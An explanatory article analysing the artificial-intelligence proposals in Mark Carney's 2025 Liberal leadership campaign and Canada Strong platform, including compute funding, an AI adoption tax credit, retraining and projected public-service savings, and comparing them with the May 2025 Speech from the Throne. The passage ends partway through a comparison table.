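# AI in Mark Carney's 2025 Liberal campaign platform and Speech from the Throne

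## Canadian AI policy in early 2025 and Carney's leadership proposals

Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of Canada and of the Bank of England, became leader of the Liberal Party of Canada on 9 March 2025 and won the federal election on 28 April. His government set out its agenda on 27 May in a Speech from the Throne, which the government writes and the monarch or a representative reads to open a session of Parliament. Carney made proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) in his leadership campaign and in the Liberals' election platform, Canada Strong, released on 19 April. He promised data centres, help for businesses that adopt AI, retraining for workers and a more productive public service. He treated AI mainly as a means to economic growth and cheaper government. The published text of the Speech does not mention AI.

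### What Carney took over

In 2017 Canada became the first country to launch a national AI strategy. It is home to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the basic work on neural networks, and to Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning. *Can Canada Compute?* (Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen, 2024), a report for the Dais, a Toronto think tank, contrasted this record with a much weaker one in business. Fewer than one in 25 Canadian firms reported using AI, the second-lowest share in the G7. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen hoped that wider use might help with Canada's longstanding problem of slow productivity growth.

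Their main worry was compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services that developers need to train and run AI systems. As of November 2023, they put Canada's capacity at 41 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second), or 0.7% of the world total. The United States had 53%, Japan 10% and China 6%. Britain, the next lowest in the G7, had twice as much as Canada. Adjusted for population and the size of the economy, the American lead was smaller, but still roughly eight to eleven times Canada's capacity.

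The Canadian figure is the sum of ten supercomputer systems, nearly all run by government or universities. It excludes the cloud data centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google run in Canadian cities. Canadian companies mostly rented computing power from those American providers, often on machines outside the country. The figure therefore reflects reasonably well what Canadian researchers could use within Canada, but not what Canadian businesses could buy.

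Justin Trudeau's government had already decided to spend on the problem. Its 2024 budget set aside $2 billion over five years (all sums here are in Canadian dollars), and on 5 December 2024 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which the government announced in *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (Government of Canada, 2024). The money has three uses, which the industry department sets out in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*:

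- up to $700 million for companies and consortia that build or expand commercial AI data centres;
- up to $1 billion for public supercomputing, including a new Canadian-owned machine for researchers and industry;
- up to $300 million to help Canadian firms pay for computing time.

The same month, the government announced plans for a much larger sum, up to $15 billion in loans and equity for AI data centres that also attract money from Canadian pension funds, as the law firm Torys explained in *Opportunities with Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy and 2024 Fall Economic Statement* (2024).

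The term "sovereign" was used loosely. One early award, of $240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models. *The Conservatives and Liberals offer totally different visions for AI* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Cohere was to use the money to buy processing power from a data centre in Canada that CoreWeave was building with Nvidia chips. CoreWeave and Nvidia are both American, so Canadians would not own the data centre or make its chips.

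The Trudeau government did not complete any AI regulation. In June 2022 it tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote federal privacy law. AIDA would have set common requirements across Canada for designing, developing and using AI systems, and prohibited conduct involving them that could cause serious harm. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reviewed the parliamentary debates and found criticism from all sides. The bill left most of its detail to later regulations, and Conservative MPs called it a "massive overreach" that gave one minister power to enforce rules that had not yet been written. Brian Masse, a New Democrat, wanted the proposed AI commissioner to have stronger powers and a proper budget, while the Bloc Québécois objected that the bill did not address copyright. Amendments in November 2023 partly addressed the criticism by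 naming some of the "high-impact" systems the bill would cover.

A committee was still reviewing C-27 clause by clause when Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign, according to Gowling WLG. The same day, he had Parliament prorogued, or suspended, until 24 March. Blakes explained in *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) that prorogation ends every bill that has not passed, and that a government must reintroduce a bill at first reading to revive it. Baker McKenzie still saw agreement among the major parties that Canada needed a national AI framework, and thought it "fairly safe to assume" that a new Liberal government would use AIDA as its guide.

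By December 2025, Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was planning to revive the privacy part of Bill C-27 without its broad AI rules, according to the Canadian Press report *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (paNOW, 2025).

### The fiscal plan of 19 February

Four candidates remained in the race to succeed Trudeau at the end of February: Mark Carney, former finance minister Chrystia Freeland, former government House leader Karina Gould and former Quebec MP Frank Baylis. Carney's campaign website listed five policy plans, on internal trade, the economy, housing, the federal budget and climate, but none on AI. His AI proposals are in the budget plan and on a broader, undated page of economic "pillars".

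Carney presented the budget plan in a speech in Toronto on 19 February. In the written version, *Spend Less. Invest More*, he argued that Ottawa spends too much while the country invests too little. Federal spending, excluding major transfers and interest on the debt, had grown by about 9% a year over the past decade, and the federal workforce had grown by more than 40% since 2015. Business investment fell from 14% of GDP in 2014 to 11% in 2024. He said Canada was also falling behind in compute, and named the United States, Japan and China as the leaders.

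The investment figure covers all business spending on non-residential buildings, machinery, equipment and intellectual property, so it shows a general weakness but nothing about AI in particular. The compute claim rests on Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen, whom Carney cites on both pages. They called for urgent action, but also wrote that the benefits to the wider economy "remain speculative" and that full sovereignty in compute might be neither achievable nor worth its cost. Carney adopted their diagnosis without mentioning these doubts.

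Carney proposed splitting federal spending into two budgets. The operating budget would cover the government's day-to-day costs, and he would balance it within three years. The capital budget would cover investment, and he would allow it to run "a small deficit". Capital spending was then about 1% of GDP. Federal debt would have to shrink relative to GDP over the budget period. He also promised legislation to keep capital spending within these limits, and a stronger role for the Parliamentary Budget Officer, the independent office that estimates what federal measures cost.

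AI has a role in both budgets, as a way to save money in the operating budget and as an investment in the capital budget. Carney promised to maintain pensions, employment insurance, child benefits and transfers to the provinces, so the savings would have to come from other federal spending, mainly the cost of running the government and its programs.

The definition of capital was also broad. It included tax credits and faster write-offs meant to draw private investment into "cutting-edge industries", as well as roads, housing and military equipment made in Canada. Under that definition, the federal government might borrow to pay for an AI tax break and still report a balanced operating budget, though Carney did not say whether he would count AI incentives as capital.

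Carney gave no level for his cap on the public service, no target for spending cuts and no figure for how much of the new investment would be public money, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney vows to rein in government spending, cap public service in Canada*.

### The AI proposals

The pillars page from Mark Carney's campaign has the fuller list, beginning with the federal government. Carney would use AI and machine learning "to boost productivity and cut costs across government", and would deploy AI across federal services to reduce waste and improve delivery. The same passage promises to cap the size of the public service. Together, the two promises imply that software would do work that Ottawa had until then hired people to do, though Carney named no department, task or system where this would happen. The April platform later relied on savings from government productivity.

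The outgoing government again acted before Carney. On 4 March, five days before the leadership result, Treasury Board president Ginette Petitpas Taylor launched what her department called the "first-ever Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the federal public service" (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025). The Logic pointed out that the plan had no timelines or budgets. Petitpas Taylor stressed that AI was a tool for public servants and "not there to replace them". Carney's published proposals contain no such assurance, but they do not threaten layoffs either. His cap would stop the public service from growing, and he described it in the fiscal plan as an initial step.

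Carney's second proposal was to "catalyse major investments in AI infrastructure" to strengthen Canada's position in developing AI models. "Catalyse" is his usual word for using public money to attract several times as much private money. Trudeau's data-centre fund and the planned pension-fund loans followed the same principle, and Carney did not say whether he would enlarge, replace or continue them.

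For businesses, Carney promised to "incentivise the application of AI across our economy", with better services and well-paid jobs as the expected result. This addressed the gap between strong research and low adoption that Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen had identified. But an incentive can be a grant, a loan, a tax credit or free advice, and each reaches different firms. A tax credit, for example, does little for a company that does not know how it would use AI. Carney did not choose among these options until the April platform.

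Carney would also work with provinces and territories to apply AI to "productivity challenges in health care, education, and construction". These fields are a sensible choice if the aim is to raise productivity where it matters to most people, and construction connects with his plan to build four million homes by 2035. But provinces run the hospitals and schools, so Ottawa can offer money and persuade but cannot install AI in them by itself. The pillars page includes no offer of money for this purpose.

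In a passage on social support, Carney promised to "reskill and retrain workers for the technological revolution" so that AI "works for all Canadians". This was the closest he came to acknowledging that some people might lose their jobs to AI. He did not say who would qualify, who would do the training, what it would cost, or whether help would come before or after a worker lost a job.

### "The largest AI market in the world"

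Carney wrote on both pages, in almost identical words, that to lead in AI, Canada should build competitive data centres that are "wired into the largest AI market in the world". He did not name the market, but he almost certainly meant the United States. It borders Canada, it had more than half of the computing capacity that Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen counted, and its companies already supplied most of the cloud computing that Canadian firms used. China is the only other plausible candidate, and Carney listed it among the threats to Canada on the pillars page.

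The next sentence, also on both pages, is about diversifying trade away from the United States through new ports and trade corridors. Further down the pillars page, Carney writes that it is "vital that we reduce our dependence" on America, and just before the data-centre proposal he complains that Canada relies on the United States as its main energy customer. Data centres turn electricity into a service that can be sold, so if Canada built them for American AI companies, it would still be exporting its power to the United States, but in another form.

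There is still a reasonable case for doing so. So few Canadian firms used AI that domestic demand might not have filled large new data centres, and private investors would want to see customers before paying for one. Data centres in Canada would also be subject to Canadian law, and Canadian researchers and startups might get a share of the capacity. Carney said the United States would "always be an important trading partner" and never called for a break with it.

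But he did not make this case on either page, and he set no conditions to secure the benefits, such as Canadian ownership or a reserved share for Canadian users. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen had warned that access to American cloud services "depends on a reliable American policy regime". By February 2025, Donald Trump was threatening tariffs on Canadian goods, which made that reliability hard to assume. The term technological sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on, first appeared in Carney's promises in the April platform.

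### Risk, and the other candidates

Carney said little about the dangers of AI. He wrote that government must harness it "with a clear focus on serving the public good", which he did not define. His other reference to risk concerns "an emboldened China seeking to gain the advantage in tech and AI". The danger there is that a rival gets ahead, which is a reason to build faster. He lists climate change, pandemics, trade threats and wildfires as threats Canada should protect itself against, but not AI. He did not argue against regulation, but neither page proposes AI safety rules, testing of powerful systems before release or a successor to AIDA, which had lapsed only weeks before.

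Carney's rivals offered less on AI, though some of their proposals were more specific. Gould proposed a fund to start new businesses in AI, green technology and biotechnology, and Baylis promised to let doctors and nurses use AI tools to write reports to reduce their paperwork, according to *Liberal leadership contenders make their pitch*, published in The Hill Times before the debates of 24 and 25 February.

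Freeland, who had announced the Cohere award as deputy prime minister, addressed AI through defence and trade policy. Her campaign's *A Canadian Plan for Jobs and Growth* promised to build up Canadian suppliers for the armed forces, with a focus on Canadian AI and quantum computing, and to restrict American companies' access to federal contracts. Her position on dependence on the United States was clearer than Carney's, but narrower.

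The leadership debates added little detail. After the English debate, the journalist Dale Smith (2025) complained in *Roundup a mixed bag from the English debate* that the candidates could only answer a question about raising productivity by "wav[ing] their hands and say[ing] 'AI,'" as if it were a magic word. Smith criticized all four candidates, but the complaint fits Carney's written proposals fairly well because they identify where AI should raise productivity but give very little detail on how. Carney's victory speech on 9 March, which CTV News published in *Read Mark Carney's full speech after becoming Liberal leader*, repeated the line about a government that "spends less so Canada can invest more" but did not mention AI.

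## The AI promises in the April 2025 platform

Carney released the Canada Strong platform nine days before the election, after the leaders' debates had ended and advance voting had begun, Global News reported in *Liberal Party of Canada releases late-stage election platform* (2025). His rivals therefore had no chance to question him about the costed version in a debate.

The Liberals called AI "the key to unlocking productivity" and wrote that Canada "used to lead the world" in the field but had fallen behind, in a passage that Freezenet's *The Liberal Party Platform Examined* reproduces. This is the leadership campaign's argument again, but now with prices. The Liberal Party of Canada's *Fiscal and Costing Plan* has five lines that bear on it, in millions of dollars:

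| Promise | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 1,500 | 1,000 | – | – | 2,500 |
| AI tax credit for smaller firms | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Commercialization of Canadian AI | 9 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 46 |
| Investment in start-ups and innovation | 406 | 554 | 582 | 607 | 2,149 |
| Mid-career training | – | 150 | 150 | 150 | 450 |

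The first three lines, which fund AI directly, add up to about $2.95 billion over four years, or 2.3% of the $129 billion in new measures. For comparison, the Liberals set aside about $22 billion for their income tax cut. Direct AI spending drops from $1.6 billion in the first year to $112 million in the third because the infrastructure money stops in March 2027.

### Data centres and "technological sovereignty"

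The infrastructure promise is in *Unite*, the first chapter of the Liberal Party of Canada's platform, alongside promises on ports, railways and the electricity grid. The Liberals wanted to "catalyze the construction and development of AI infrastructure", including data storage and computing capacity. But the $2.5 billion was also meant for communication networks, rural broadband and mobile service, and they did not say how they would divide it. If half went to broadband and mobile networks, the three AI spending lines would total about $1.7 billion, or 1.3% of the cost of the new measures.

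Hemmadi reported that the money would come on top of the existing $2 billion compute strategy and a $3.23 billion broadband fund. The schedule was ambitious because the 2025-26 fiscal year had started on 1 April, leaving a new government about eleven months to commit the first $1.5 billion, much of it to projects that take years to plan and build.

The Liberals also promised to make Canada "the best place in the world to build data centres" by investing in energy and cutting red tape, according to text that VoteMate's *Technology and the digital economy platforms* (2025) copied from the party's website. They did not name the rules they would cut. Elsewhere in the platform they proposed a Major Federal Project Office that would decide on large projects within two years instead of five, but their examples of nation-building projects were things like ports, high-speed rail and hydrogen production.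 A data centre mostly needs permission to use a site and a connection to the power grid. In Canada, municipalities, provinces and their utilities usually make those decisions, so removing federal obstacles could still leave the main ones in place.

Electricity is the more serious constraint. An article in the magazine Policy Options argues that Canada's cheap renewable power attracts companies that want more compute, and that their demand strains the grid and leaves less energy for other projects needed to shift away from fossil fuels. It cites an International Energy Agency finding that data centres' energy demand had grown by 12% a year over five years. The Liberals budgeted $500 million a year from 2026-27 for an east-west electricity grid, but this was only a partial answer, because new transmission lines can move surplus power from Quebec or Manitoba to where a data centre needs it but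 cannot generate more. The Liberals said the grid would serve homes, businesses and resource projects, and did not mention data centres.

The purpose of the data centres had changed since the leadership campaign. In February, Carney wanted them to serve what was almost certainly the American market. In April, the Liberals wrote that Canada needed the capacity to deploy future AI and to "ensure we have technological sovereignty". The trade war is a likely reason for the change, since *Unite* opens by warning that Canada's "sovereignty is under threat". The two aims are compatible in principle, because a data centre could sell most of its capacity to American customers and reserve the rest for Canadians. But the Liberals attached no such condition to the federal money, and they did not withdraw the earlier proposal or explain how the new aim related to it.

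The Liberals did not define technological sovereignty either. An American company's data centre in Quebec would count if the term means location, but not if it means ownership. If it means legal control, the answer is mixed, because Canadian law would apply to the building, but American law can oblige American companies to hand over data they store abroad. The Liberals promised to build with "the private sector", which could mean any of these arrangements.

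Solon Angel, who runs the Ottawa start-up Remitian, set a stricter test of sovereignty. He told Hemmadi that a proper sovereign compute strategy would give Canada "control over the chips", which it does not have, and that the Liberals' money would go to the foreign companies that supply the data centres' chips. He is right that much of it would, since chips make up a large part of the cost of an AI data centre and the leading suppliers are foreign. But nearly every country would fail his test, and a single advanced chip factory costs several times the whole $2.5 billion. The Liberals could have secured Canadian ownership of data centres or guaranteed access for Canadian users with that sum, but they promised neither.

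### The tax credit for smaller businesses

The Liberals promised small and medium-sized firms a tax credit worth 20% of the cost of "qualifying AI adoption projects". They called it the AI deployment tax credit in the platform and the AI adoption tax credit in the costing plan. A firm that spent $50,000 on customer-service software, for example, would get a $10,000 credit. The budget of $100 million a year would support at most $500 million of projects annually, or 10,000 projects of that size.

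The $100 million looks more like a round allocation than a forecast of demand. Businesses tend to take up a new tax break gradually, and the Liberals assumed they would do so with the proposed patent box, a lower tax rate on income from patents. They expected its cost to rise from $11 million to $90 million over the four years. But they budgeted the full $100 million for the AI credit every year, including the first, which had already begun. Unless Parliament capped the credit, its cost would depend on how many firms claimed it.

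The wording also leaves open which projects would qualify and how large an eligible firm could be. The Liberals also did not say whether a company with no profits, and so no tax to reduce, would receive the credit as a refund. Without a refund, many young firms would get nothing from the credit in the year they spend the money.

Companies would get the credit only "as long as they can demonstrate that they are increasing jobs". This condition fits awkwardly with a policy that the Liberals justified by productivity, or output per worker. For example, a firm with ten employees and $2 million in annual sales might use AI to let each employee handle 10% more work. If it keeps ten employees and raises sales to $2.2 million, productivity rises by 10%, but it gets no credit because it has added no jobs. If it hires an eleventh employee and sells the same $2.2 million, it qualifies even though sales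 per employee are $200,000, the same as before it used AI. To qualify and become more productive, it has to increase sales faster than staff, for instance to $2.42 million with eleven employees.

The condition stops Ottawa from paying firms to replace their workers, which would have been hard to defend during a trade war that was already threatening jobs. It also directs money to growing firms, and a country's productivity can rise when workers move to more productive firms, even if no single firm improves. But the Liberals asked companies to show only that they were adding jobs, not that AI was the reason, so a firm could claim the credit even if it would have hired the workers and done the project anyway. A manufacturer that used AI to get through a fall in exports without layoffs would get nothing, although the Liberals said that the credit should also "support existing employees".

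A different complaint came from the technology industry. Angel and Benjamin Bergen, president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents growing technology companies, told Hemmadi that the credit should require firms to buy from Canadian AI providers wherever possible. They wanted the same rule for the Office of Digital Transformation, the proposed central office for government technology. Bergen called this a "double whammy of economic stimulus" because buyers would become more efficient and sellers would earn revenue. Both men also said earlier Liberal business programmes had often sent money to foreign or undeserving firms.

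In *Unite*, the Liberals promised a government procurement strategy that favours Canadian suppliers "whenever possible" and limits foreign bidding to what Canada's trade agreements require. The strategy would presumably cover AI tools that the new office buys, but it would not cover purchases claimed under the tax credit, because private firms make those. A small business could spend its $50,000 on an American product and collect the full $10,000.

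Whether the lack of a Buy Canadian rule is a flaw depends on the credit's purpose. The Liberals presented the credit as a way to spread AI among small firms, and the origin of the software matters little for that. It matters more for technological sovereignty, which they promised in the same set of AI proposals. Angel sells AI tools to businesses and Bergen speaks for companies that do, so they would gain from a Buy Canadian rule. A bakery or a machine shop would have fewer products to choose from, and perhaps less reason to adopt AI.

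### Research institutes and start-ups

Canada has three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The Liberals promised to expand the institutes' "successful programs" that connect researchers and start-ups with businesses. This could help firms that a tax credit alone would not reach.

The platform's wording gives no amount, but the Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO) costed a specific version of the measure in *Doubling commercialization funding to National Artificial Intelligence Institutes* (2025). Under the existing federal AI strategy, each institute was receiving up to $20 million for commercialization between 2021-22 and 2025-26, or about $4 million a year. Doubling that would add $4 million a year for each of the three institutes, or $12 million in all. The PBO assumed a start on 1 July 2025, so the first fiscal year would include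 only three quarters of the increase, or $9 million. With increases for inflation, the total comes to $59 million over five years. The Liberals' costing plan has the same yearly figures but covers only four years, for a total of $46 million.

The PBO's estimate assumed that Ottawa would continue the existing funding, which was due to expire after 2025-26, and increase it with inflation. The $59 million therefore covers only the additional half of the doubled funding. If the old programme had lapsed, giving the institutes the doubled amount would have required about $24 million a year, twice what the Liberals budgeted. The PBO did not judge whether the programmes work, and the only uncertainty it named was whether the institutes would spend enough on commercialization to qualify for all the money.

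For start-ups, the Liberals proposed flow-through shares, which Canadian mining companies have long used to pay for exploration. A young company often spends heavily on research before it makes a profit, so it cannot immediately use the tax deductions from that spending. Flow-through shares let it pass those deductions on to the people who buy its new shares. If the whole sum is deductible, an investor who puts in $10,000 and pays tax at 50% could save $5,000 in tax. The investor then risks only $5,000 of their own money, which makes it easier for the company to find buyers.

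The Liberals wanted to extend this to companies in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. The costing plan lists $2.1 billion for it over four years, more than five times the cost of the AI tax credit, though nobody could say in advance how much of that AI companies would receive. Angel thought the measure could help start-ups. The measure's weakness is that the tax saving depends on what a company spends and not on whether its research succeeds, so investors have less reason to choose carefully. The saving is also largest for people in the highest tax brackets.

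Carney's other research proposal, announced on 14 April, was a defence research bureau for Canadian AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity technology (The Canadian Press, 2025). The platform named it the Bureau of Research, Engineering and Advanced Leadership in Science, or BOREALIS. According to Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, it would develop "made-in-Canada" solutions for the armed forces and the Communications Security Establishment, the agency responsible for electronic intelligence and cyber defence. At a briefing before the platform's release, a Liberal official said the military could use AI in autonomous vehicles, in war games and to process intelligence (The Greek Courier, 2025).

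The costing plan has no separate line for BOREALIS. Its money presumably comes from the roughly $18 billion in new defence spending, so the $2.95 billion for AI leaves out whatever the Liberals intended to spend on military AI. The Liberals were most explicit about wanting domestic technology in their plans for the bureau, which called for Canadian-made AI for the armed forces. They set no such requirement for the data centres or the tax credit.

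### Workers and measurement

Carney promised mid-career workers a retraining benefit of up to $15,000. He described the aim as "training and education for all, and for all time", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Liberals unveil plan for upskilling program for mid-career workers*. The budget of $150 million a year would pay the full benefit to only 10,000 people annually, or 30,000 over the three years the Liberals budgeted for. More people could take part if most chose cheaper courses.

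The Liberals aimed the benefit at priority sectors "including manufacturing, health care, construction, AI, and technology". That list is better suited to filling vacancies than to helping people whose jobs AI might take, since a bookkeeper or a call-centre agent may work in none of these sectors. The Liberals cited economic uncertainty as the reason for the measure and did not tie it to job losses from AI. They also did not say whether eligible workers had to be in a priority sector already or could use the money to move into one.

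The Liberals promised to track the effects of AI on the labour market and "rapidly adjust training programs". They also promised to track AI's wider economic effects "in real-time – not just occasionally", so that government could help people seize opportunities and leave no one behind. The costing plan has no line for this work, and the Liberals did not say which agency would do it or what it would measure.

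A tracker that counted only adoption would show success whenever firms claimed the tax credit, whether or not they became more productive. A government can find out fairly quickly how many firms use AI by asking them. Learning whether AI made those firms more productive takes longer, because early adopters may have been better managed to begin with. Separating jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to tariffs is harder still.

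Good measurement would also have helped with a dispute over the programme's premise. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, cited the Liberals' promise to "supercharge" AI adoption and wrote after the election that claims of AI revolutionizing the economy "have been overstated", though it accepted that AI could have dramatic effects. Freezenet, a Canadian site on technology and digital rights, called the platform "wafer thin" on those subjects, complained that the Liberals treated AI as a cure-all, and gave them an F-minus. Its comparison of AI with blockchain now looks weak, but its complaint about thin detail is more justified, at least for the tracking promise and the cuts to red tape, which had neither a budget line nor a stated method. The tax credit and the training benefit were more specific than anything in Carney's leadership campaign.

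### The other parties, and rules for AI

The Conservatives, led by Pierre Poilievre, by contrast proposed to cut $2.28 billion from existing AI programmes. They did not say which ones, but Hemmadi found that the figures almost exactly matched what the Liberals had pledged in the 2024 budget for the compute strategy and other AI programmes. The cut would probably have included Cohere's $240 million. Poilievre instead proposed to make building easier in general by letting investors defer tax on capital gains that they reinvested in Canada, and by setting up "shovel-ready zones" with permits already in place, which he said would help data centres too.

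Together, the Conservative cut and the new Liberal money put the two parties about $5.2 billion apart, less whatever the Liberals spent on broadband. Bergen said the cut "doesn't really speak to the moment that we're in", and argued that AI could raise productivity in farming, mining and energy, the industries Poilievre most wanted to develop. The cut didn't worry Angel, who thought the compute money was going to foreign firms anyway. The Conservative zones did at least address permits, whereas the Liberals had promised less red tape without saying how.

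Both parties were arguing about how to get more AI built and used. The Greens and the Bloc Québécois also raised regulation, which had been unresolved since AIDA lapsed in January. VoteMate lists a Green promise of a national AI framework with standards for ethical use, transparency, accountability, environmental impact and data privacy. The Bloc wanted to reopen the debate on regulating AI and to reform privacy law, but it insisted that Quebec should have jurisdiction over AI, which conflicts with the Greens' plan for national standards. Neither the Greens nor the Bloc said what their rules would require of companies developing powerful AI systems.

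VoteMate's list of Liberal technology promises contains nothing comparable. It has no successor to AIDA, no safety testing of AI systems and no reform of privacy law. Freezenet also reported finding no privacy plan in the platform, but this is weak evidence because its search missed the Liberals' promise on rural broadband. The Liberals did propose heavier penalties for sharing intimate images without consent and a law against the online sexual exploitation of children. AI image generators can make both problems worse, but neither promise mentions AI.

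In their main AI promises, the Liberals acknowledged only the economic risks of falling behind other countries, depending on foreign technology and leaving some workers out. Any commitment they made on AI safety would be elsewhere in the platform's 287 initiatives. They were under little pressure to say more. The law professor Geist (2025) wrote in August that digital policy had not been prominent in an election focused on relations with the United States, and that Carney had since been moving away from Trudeau's approach to regulating AI.

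## AI in government: the platform's savings and the Speech from the Throne

The promises on data centres, the tax credit and training would cost money, but the Liberals also planned to use AI inside the federal government, where they expected it to save money. They counted on $28 billion in savings from a more productive government, more than nine times the $2.95 billion they set aside for AI.

### The case for AI in the public service

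In the platform passage that Freezenet reproduces, the Liberals wrote that AI would reduce repetitive tasks, letting workers, including public servants, spend more time on the valuable parts of their jobs. They also described AI and other modern technologies as the way government "improves service delivery" and "maximizes efficiency and reduces cost".

A department cannot use the same hour of saved work both to improve service and to cut costs. Suppose software halves the time an official needs to process an application. If the official uses that time to clear a backlog or handle harder cases, the public gets better service, but the wage bill stays the same. The government saves money only if it employs fewer people than it otherwise would. The Liberals did not say how they would divide the gains between better service and lower cost.

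Ottawa already had tools meant to improve service. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, which Petitpas Taylor had launched in March, describes an assistant for staff working through a backlog of public servants' pay cases. The assistant automates routine steps so that staff can concentrate on complicated cases.

To spread such tools, the Liberals proposed an Office of Digital Transformation "at the centre of government". According to VoteMate's copy of the platform, the office would find useful technology, introduce it and extend it across departments, remove duplicate red tape, and centralize "innovative procurement". A central buyer can negotiate one contract for a tool that many departments need and share what worked in one department with others, but a poor choice also affects many departments.

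The Liberals presented AI only as a possible part of the office's work, which "could mean using AI to address government service backlogs". They named no backlog and set no target for reducing one. Canadian Government Executive described the office as a response to the March strategy, which had called for an AI centre of expertise, and noted that existing departments already did this kind of work.

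The Liberal Party of Canada's costing plan has no line for the office. The nearest item is $33 million over two years for digital immigration services. The Liberals said they would put an unspecified part of their productivity savings back into technology and staff. That money could have paid for the office, but they expected no savings before April 2026. Carney's government later announced an agency with a similar purpose, Digital Transformation Canada.

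### The $28 billion

The costing plan lists "savings from increased government productivity" as a single line. The table shows, in billions of dollars, those savings and the forecast balance of the operating budget, which covers day-to-day spending. The last column shows the balance without the savings, with everything else unchanged.

| Fiscal year | Productivity savings | Operating balance | Balance without the savings |
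|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | – | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| 2026-27 | 6.0 | −9.1 | −15.1 |
| 2027-28 | 9.0 | −8.6 | −17.6 |
| 2028-29 | 13.0 | +0.2 | −12.8 |

Carney's promise to balance the operating budget therefore depended on these savings. The surplus for 2028-29 is $222 million, less than 2% of that year's savings, so even a small shortfall in the savings would have produced a deficit. In February Carney had promised balance within three years. Ballingall and MacCharles (2025), in *Mark Carney unveils Liberal party's election platform*, pointed out that the plan reached balance only in the fourth fiscal year.

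The Liberals did not say what share of the $28 billion in savings they expected from AI. They promised a comprehensive spending review that would automate routine tasks and inquiries from the public, but also merge services, combine similar grants, use fewer consultants, and manage lawsuits and government property better. Ballingall and MacCharles reported that when Carney explained the savings at the platform launch, he spoke of attrition, consultants and overlapping programs. The $28 billion therefore includes savings from other measures, and AI may have been a small part of it.

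The Liberals also promised to cap the public service rather than cut it, and described automation as a way of "reducing the need for additional hiring". But avoiding new hiring saves money only if the budget forecast includes that hiring. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives (CCPA) found that Ottawa already expected its operating expenses to stay at about $130 billion a year until 2028-29, so AI that only let departments avoid extra hiring would have saved little against that forecast. To save more, departments would have to leave posts empty when people retired or resigned, and use AI to help the remaining staff do the work. This fits Carney's remark about attrition, but it would shrink the public service rather than just cap it.

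The CCPA also estimated how deep the cuts would have to be. The $13 billion in savings promised for 2028-29 is about 10% of forecast operating expenses. If the government spared National Defence, whose budget was growing, the figure rose to 15% for the other departments. The CCPA then excluded costs such as buildings, equipment and utilities, and allowed for $1.2 billion in savings from bringing consultants' work in-house. That left a cut of 24%, almost all of it from pay. The CCPA concluded that "finding efficiencies using AI" could not save that much and that the government would have to cut jobs across the board.

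The 24% is probably too high. The CCPA assumed that the government would leave grants and other transfers alone, although the Liberals had named combining grants as one of the review's aims. It also assumed that public servants would take over the consultants' work, when the government could stop doing some of it. Any savings from grants would also lower the 10%, because the CCPA set the whole $13 billion against operating expenses. But unless most of the $13 billion came from grants, departments still faced a large cut to a budget that was not expected to grow.

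Bell Canada said it had saved $20 million in labour costs by using Google's AI to automate some of its customer service, according to BetaKit's *Prime Minister Mark Carney's mandate letter calls for government to deploy AI*. For AI to provide even a tenth of the $13 billion, the government would need to save 65 times as much every year. The government could save more than Bell, because Bell's figure comes from one use of AI and the government is far larger, with many more routine tasks to automate. But the comparison suggests that AI would have to change the work of many departments at once. The first $6 billion was due in the fiscal year starting in April 2026.

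The Institute of Fiscal Studies and Democracy (IFSD), a research institute in Ottawa, viewed the platform as a whole more favourably. Its *Fiscal Credibility Assessment Liberal Party of Canada Platform 2025* (2025) gave the Liberals 35 points out of 44 and an overall rating of "good". The IFSD was more doubtful about the savings. It called the spending review one of the most significant since the 1990s, but warned that if the government ran it as "an administrative efficiency exercise, it will likely struggle to hit its fiscal target". It also criticized the Liberals for including no contingency reserve and for not discussing whether the government had the capacity to carry out its plans.

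The IFSD's warning applies to AI because automating routine tasks is an administrative efficiency, whereas the large savings of the 1990s came from a much broader review. Canadian Government Executive put those savings at $27.2 billion between 1994-95 and 1998-99, and noted that the government of the day had been free to cut transfers to provinces and individuals. Because Carney had ruled out such cuts, the magazine doubted that he could save as much.

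Carney was more confident. "I fully expect that we are going to exceed those cost reductions," he said, as quoted in the NDP's *Carney says "I fully expect we are going to exceed" $28 billion in cuts* (2025). The NDP, a rival party, called the cuts "undefined", which was fair, since the costing plan does not divide the $28 billion by department, program or method.

### The Speech of 27 May

King Charles III read the Speech from the Throne in Ottawa on 27 May. Carney's team had written it, according to *King Charles' throne speech touts Canadian pride and economic ambition* (Smith, Osman and Reevely, 2025). The English text, in *Building Canada Strong* (Government of Canada, 2025), never mentions artificial intelligence.

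In the Speech from the Throne, the government promised to balance its operating budget within three years by cutting waste, capping the public service, ending duplicated work and "deploying technology to improve public sector productivity". This is the speech's closest reference to AI in government. The technology could include AI, but the government could also keep the promise using only other tools, such as online forms or a new payroll system.

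In the other relevant passage, the government aims to "build Canada into the world's leading hub for science and innovation". This aim comes at the end of a list of benefits the government expected from removing trade barriers and approving large projects faster. The government attached no research program or budget to it.

The table compares the platform's AI promises with the closest passages in the Speech. It includes one promise on AI misuse, which was to make it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes without consent, according to *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (Karadeglija, 2025).

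| Platform promise | Closest passage in the Speech |
|---|---|
| Office of Digital Transformation | "Deploying technology" in government |
| AI data centres and technological sovereignty | Faster approval of major projects; sovereignty in connection with defence and borders |
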